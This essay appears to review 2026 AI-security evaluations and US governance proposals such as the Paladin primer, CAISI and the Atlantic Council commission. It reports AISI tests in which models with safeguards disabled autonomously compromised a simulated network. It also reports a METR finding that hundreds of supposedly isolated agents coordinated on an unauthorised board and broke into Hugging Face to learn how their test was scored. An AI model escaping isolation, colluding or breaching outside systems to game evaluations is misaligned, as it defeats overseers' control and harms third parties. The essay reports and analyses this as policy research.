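On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

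The new network, Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave them only that goal and did not deliberately build in a way to reach it. The models designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

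Several conditions made the task easier. AISI turned off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. The network had automated protection but no security team, and its software lacked the latest patches. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. An error in a router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected services directly.

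Unlike most real networks, this one was also small and used no cloud services. It had no real users or old, forgotten systems, which often give an attacker more ways in. AISI added that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

Even with these conditions, the test supports the article's prediction that AI could link the stages of an attack and complete them in hours. The article reserved that prediction for AGI, but the OpenAI models did this as general-purpose language models. They did not choose their own target or run a campaign of the kind the article imagined. Still, a policymaker who waited for AGI before preparing would have waited too long. Walden and her co-authors urged companies to secure AI systems before AGI arrived, and that advice has held up better than their description of current AI.

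AISI tested only attacks, so its result cannot show whether defenders are adopting AI fast enough. Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, which matches the main concern in the article. But at the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks.

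Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved was new. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap, open models, which anyone can download.

The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the lag between the best closed models and open ones at about four months, and reports that AISI regards this as time for defenders to prepare. AISI showed how to use that time in a two-week trial, in which it used frontier models to examine its own cloud systems and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

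Software makers are also finding flaws faster. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But a patch protects a hospital or water company only once someone installs it. Those who write patches may already be moving much faster than those who install them, yet the article treats defenders as one group that must move faster. Its advice on technical literacy and common standards would do little for a small utility with nobody to install patches.

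## Proposals for governing AI

On 9 June 2026, the Paladin Global Institute published *The Governance Layer*, a primer on governance, which was the weakest row in the 2025 primer's table. It distinguishes external governance (laws, regulations, court decisions and standards) from internal governance, which is what a company does to follow them, such as keeping a register of its models and planning for failures. In the institute's view, a law succeeds only if it changes what people inside the company do.

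### Trusted and trustworthy AI

People trust an AI system when they rely on it. A system is trustworthy when it has qualities that justify that reliance, such as reliability, fairness and protection of privacy. Millions of people might follow medical advice from a chatbot that nobody has tested, while doctors might ignore a well-tested diagnostic tool because they dislike it.

The institute wants policymakers to ask whether a system has "demonstrated the properties that warrant trust". The evidence it accepts includes tests before release with published results, adversarial testing (red-teaming), records of how well the system works for different groups, and independent audits. The institute does not accept popularity or a developer's own assurances as evidence.

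The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If doctors reject a good tool, a clearer explanation may help. If the public loses confidence in an untested chatbot, the developer needs to test it, and a publicity campaign would only hide the problem. But the institute doesn't say how good the results have to be. A tool that missed one tumour in five would be untrustworthy even if the company honestly published that result.

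### Three classes of autonomous system

| Class | Oversight the institute wants |
|---|---|
| Narrow systems already working in critical infrastructure | Certification before use, tests in rare and hostile conditions, monitoring, real-time incident reports, fail-safes, clear legal responsibility |
| Agentic AI, which carries out complex tasks with a high degree of autonomy | Audit trails, understandable explanations, limits on behaviour with automatic detection of breaches |
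| Advanced AI with transformative and unpredictable abilities | Closer oversight above set levels of capability, red-teaming, restricted release until developers prove safety, international cooperation |

Existing regulators would handle the narrow systems. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would oversee medical AI, and the road safety regulator would oversee self-driving cars.

The classes overlap because a company can use the same general-purpose model to monitor a pump, write software and look for security flaws. The institute also defines agentic AI as able to do most complex tasks nearly as well as humans, citing Walden's October 2025 article on artificial general intelligence. She and her co-authors treated that technology as a future one, but the institute makes it the middle of its three classes.

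For the most advanced systems, the institute recommends "preparatory measures with minimal costs". One of those measures is to restrict deployment until developers have proved a system safe. This could cost a leading developer billions of dollars in lost sales, which may be worth paying but isn't a minimal cost.

The institute also warns against relying on "kill switches", which it believes give false confidence. It doesn't explain why, but a switch only helps if someone notices the problem in time, and a fast-moving agent can do a lot of damage in minutes. A hospital may also depend on a system too heavily to turn it off. The institute prefers oversight during development, release in stages and human control over important decisions. It still wants fail-safes in narrow systems, so it objects only to treating an off switch as the main protection.

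### Understanding first, regulation second

The institute wants Congress to "legislate for understanding first". In the first phase, Congress would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that works on AI standards and testing, to map the risks in each layer of the AI tech stack. The Justice Department would report each year on conflicts between federal and state law. Agencies would explain which layers their major new rules affect, and a council of federal and state officials would discuss conflicts and gaps.

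In the second phase, Congress would use this evidence to set national minimum standards for models, infrastructure and certain rights. States could exceed these standards. Congress could also override state law, but only where the evidence showed a specific conflict. The institute opposes "wholesale wipeouts and moratoriums".

The order of steps in the institute's plan favours the states. Their laws would stay in force while Congress gathered evidence, and opponents would have to document actual conflicts instead of just complaining about a patchwork. Lawmakers in all fifty states introduced or passed AI bills in 2025. That December, the White House issued an executive order that raised the possibility of preempting state rules it saw as barriers to innovation.

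The plan's biggest weakness is that it has no deadlines. The institute argues that annual reviews and multi-year legislation are too slow for AI. It cites the security company Palo Alto Networks's finding that in the fastest 25% of intrusions in 2025, attackers took 72 minutes to steal data, down from nearly five hours a year earlier. Yet the plan's first phase relies on annual reports and its second on Congress. Without deadlines, companies that oppose regulation could keep asking for more study.

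Anthropic reported that more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged over 16 million messages with its models in campaigns to copy their abilities. The institute says that no law treats this copying as a controlled transfer of technology and that no agency is responsible for detecting it, but none of its recommendations deals with the problem directly.

### Which state laws would survive

The primer's two appendices divide the work of governing AI between federal and state governments. For example, the institute would let Congress preempt a state's requirement that every AI model sold there have a state certificate, if the state's tests conflicted with federal ones. Developers usually offer the same model nationwide and might otherwise have to satisfy 50 sets of tests.

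If a state required employers to tell job applicants when AI screens their applications, explain rejections and offer an appeal to a person, the rule would normally stand because it governs how employers in the state use AI. The institute says states should take the lead in hiring, housing, education, health care and policing. Congress would override the rule only if it clearly conflicted with federal regulation of a sector or with national security.

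In practice, the two kinds of law are harder to separate. The institute would also let states demand model documentation and audits for high-risk uses such as hiring. An employer that buys a model doesn't know how the developer trained it and would have to ask. If 50 states required different documents, developers would face much the same patchwork.

States could set stricter data rules than the federal floor only if those rules were "interoperable" with the national ones. The institute does not say who would decide whether they were.

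### CAISI as standard-setter and investigator

The institute wants CAISI to set standards, coordinate the response to incidents and review serious ones. It compares the reviews to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes.

But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the NTSB, writes the rules for aviation. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticise regulators freely. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the NTSB urged the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. CAISI, by contrast, would have to judge its own test if an AI system passed it and then failed badly.

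A separate review board would be more credible. Walden made the same argument about the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, when she asked Congress to give that board independence and subpoena power, neither of which the primer proposes for CAISI's reviews. There are still reasons to combine the jobs. Few people have the expertise, and the institute admits that recruiting them will be hard. CAISI would also leave much of the enforcement to other regulators, so it would have less to defend than an agency that had licensed the product.

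The Commerce Department created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. Congress had not passed a law establishing CAISI when the primer appeared, so a future administration could have closed it without asking Congress. Such a law was unlikely to pass in 2026. In October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role in AI.

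On 12 June, three days after the primer came out, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that until Congress acts, developers' main products "can be suspended with little warning".

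That episode counts against the institute's suggestion to house CAISI in the bureau that administers export controls. Companies would be less willing to report failures to a bureau that could take their products off the market. The institute's other suggestion, to keep CAISI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is safer.

### What a review would have to find out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

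These findings require different repairs. The message board shows that the barriers between agents failed, which engineers can fix at the infrastructure layer. The motive suggests a problem at the model layer, because agents that go this far to learn about their scores may do so in other tests too. An investigation limited to how the agents got into Hugging Face would have missed both problems.

The case also exposes a gap in the institute's proposals. The institute wants operators to report serious incidents after deployment, but these agents were in a test. It also wants more adversarial testing before release, which would create more opportunities for accidents like this one, so the duty to report should cover tests. Certification also depends on tests that work, and the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warned in September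 that the most advanced AI was exposing the limits of current tests.

METR, a non-profit, has no legal power to demand a company's records. A government reviewer could have that power, but the company might then worry about lawsuits. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. In aviation, Congress has barred the NTSB's conclusions from being used in suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The institute wants both public incident reviews and clear legal liability, but it doesn't say whether lawyers could use the reviews in court.

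### Whether algorithms have free speech

The institute claims that the First Amendment's free-speech protection covers algorithms and that laws on AI models must therefore be narrow. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could moderate posts.

The Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts had not considered the full range of activities the laws covered. The majority also explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, and that the First Amendment protects those choices even if an algorithm carries them out.

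This protection covers a company's editorial choices, not algorithms in general. The majority expressly did not decide whether it covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether it would still apply if a company left it to an AI tool to determine which posts were hateful. The Court did not rule whether a chatbot's answers or a model's weights are speech.

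The institute therefore overstates the ruling, and its reading would undermine its own proposals. If models were protected speech, mandatory certification before release could resemble requiring a licence to speak. A law requiring tests of whether a model can break into a power company is much more likely to survive in court than one dictating what a chatbot may say about politics. A documentation requirement is less certain to survive, because it forces companies to make statements.

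The institute has a stronger argument when it cites *West Virginia v. EPA*. In that 2022 case, the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance, which is a good reason to put any new regulatory powers into law.

### From internet protocols to liability

In 2025, Walden and Lynch cited internet protocols as a model and preferred industry standards to rigid regulation. A year later, the institute says that the internet's early frameworks "overlooked the importance of governance" and left digital infrastructure exposed to attackers. It now wants certification of high-risk models, mandatory incident reports, and liability for those who develop, deploy or distribute AI. It says such liability schemes "failed to take root with the Internet".

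The new position partly develops the earlier one. Both primers use the same layers and favour adaptable standards that industry helps to write. But the institute has changed its view on whether government should compel companies to act, and it does not acknowledge the change. Its new view is closer to the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for making software companies liable for insecure products.

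### Support and impatience

David Hoffman, the Paladin adviser at Duke University, endorsed the primer a week after its release. He argues that people cannot protect themselves by reading the small print, because no consumer can tell from a model's documentation whether its developer trained it responsibly. He would instead require companies to show regulators that their safeguards work. He particularly likes the proposed incident reviews, and says that publishing findings after every failure made aviation trustworthy.

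At the end of the article, Hoffman discloses that he reviewed *The AI Tech Stack* and sits on an advisory board, and that Paladin has funded two cybersecurity education programmes.

Although he supports the institute's plan, he writes that Congress "appears unable to deliver" a federal privacy law, which experts have long agreed is needed, and he expects states and cities to fill the gap. If he is right, the plan may never reach its second phase, because it begins with Congress.

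Baird, who was not responding to the primer, also wants Congress to study its options, through a bipartisan commission. But she would impose some requirements right away, including embedded independent reviewers. She argues that when the people building a technology warn that it could cause catastrophe, the debate over whether government should act is over. Her approach deals better with the risk of delay, and Congress could combine it with the institute's mapping.

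### The Atlantic Council commission

Walden also co-chaired a much larger project, the GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Ron Ash, the chief executive of Accenture Federal Services. The Atlantic Council (2025), a Washington think tank on whose board Walden sits, launched it in November 2025. The commissioners included executives from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. Frederick Kempe, the think tank's president and a commissioner, wrote in an Atlantic Council column that the members' companies represented about a quarter of US stock market value. In her launch statement, Walden called for new alliances "across borders, industries, and sectors".

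The commission published its report on 1 June 2026, eight days before the primer. Atlantic Council staff and contributors wrote the chapters of the council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), which carries a notice that readers should not attribute its findings to any individual commissioner. *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, also from the council, adds that not every member necessarily endorses the findings.

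Walden signed the co-chairs' note, which calls for "a new model of public and private partnership" and warns that time for change is running out. She and Ash spoke on the opening panel at the report's launch, "The AI era: What the US must get right", according to the Atlantic Council's *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (2026).

The commission's recommendations go far beyond security. It wants more federal research money, a visa for AI specialists, faster permits for power projects and stronger American open-source models. Data centres would pay the full cost of infrastructure built only for them. Abroad, the commission wants the United States to build AI systems with its allies instead of just selling them American ones. It also wants a national scorecard to track progress in these areas.

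The commission's security proposals resemble those in Walden's January 2025 testimony. It wants Congress to permanently renew the 2015 information-sharing law, strengthen the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and create a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The commission and the institute agree less on AI governance.

| Subject | Institute | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Map the risks first, then set floors | Develop mandatory and voluntary standards without a separate mapping phase |
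| State law | Preempt only documented conflicts | Avoid "poorly designed" preemption, with no test for what that means |
| CAISI | Set standards and review AI incidents | Develop guidance for security risks specific to AI |
| Investigations | A job for CAISI | A successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board for major cyber incidents |
| Duties on developers | Certification of high-risk models and legal liability | Transparency and incident reporting, but no certification or liability in the governance chapter |

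The commission's narrower role for CAISI is more realistic. Established bodies would handle general cybersecurity so that CAISI could concentrate on what is new about AI, and a separate investigative body would avoid the conflict in the institute's plan. The institute's plan is more useful on preemption because it gives Congress a way to decide which state laws to displace. The commission may have left out liability because many commissioners work for companies that would bear the cost, but nothing in its report shows that they blocked a proposal.

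Both groups consider public trust essential. The Atlantic Council cites a survey in which 38% of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79% to 84% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. The institute distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, and by that distinction these figures measure trust but don't show whether Chinese AI is more trustworthy. The commission recognises that safe and reliable systems come first, but it also treats the speed at which agencies buy and deploy AI as one of the clearest signs of good governance, although speed doesn't show whether the AI is reliable.

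The commission also uses "kill switch" in a different sense from the institute, to mean Washington's power to shut off American AI systems. It reports that allies fear Washington could do this to win a diplomatic dispute, which encourages them to build their own systems. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, which gave those allies a new reason to worry.
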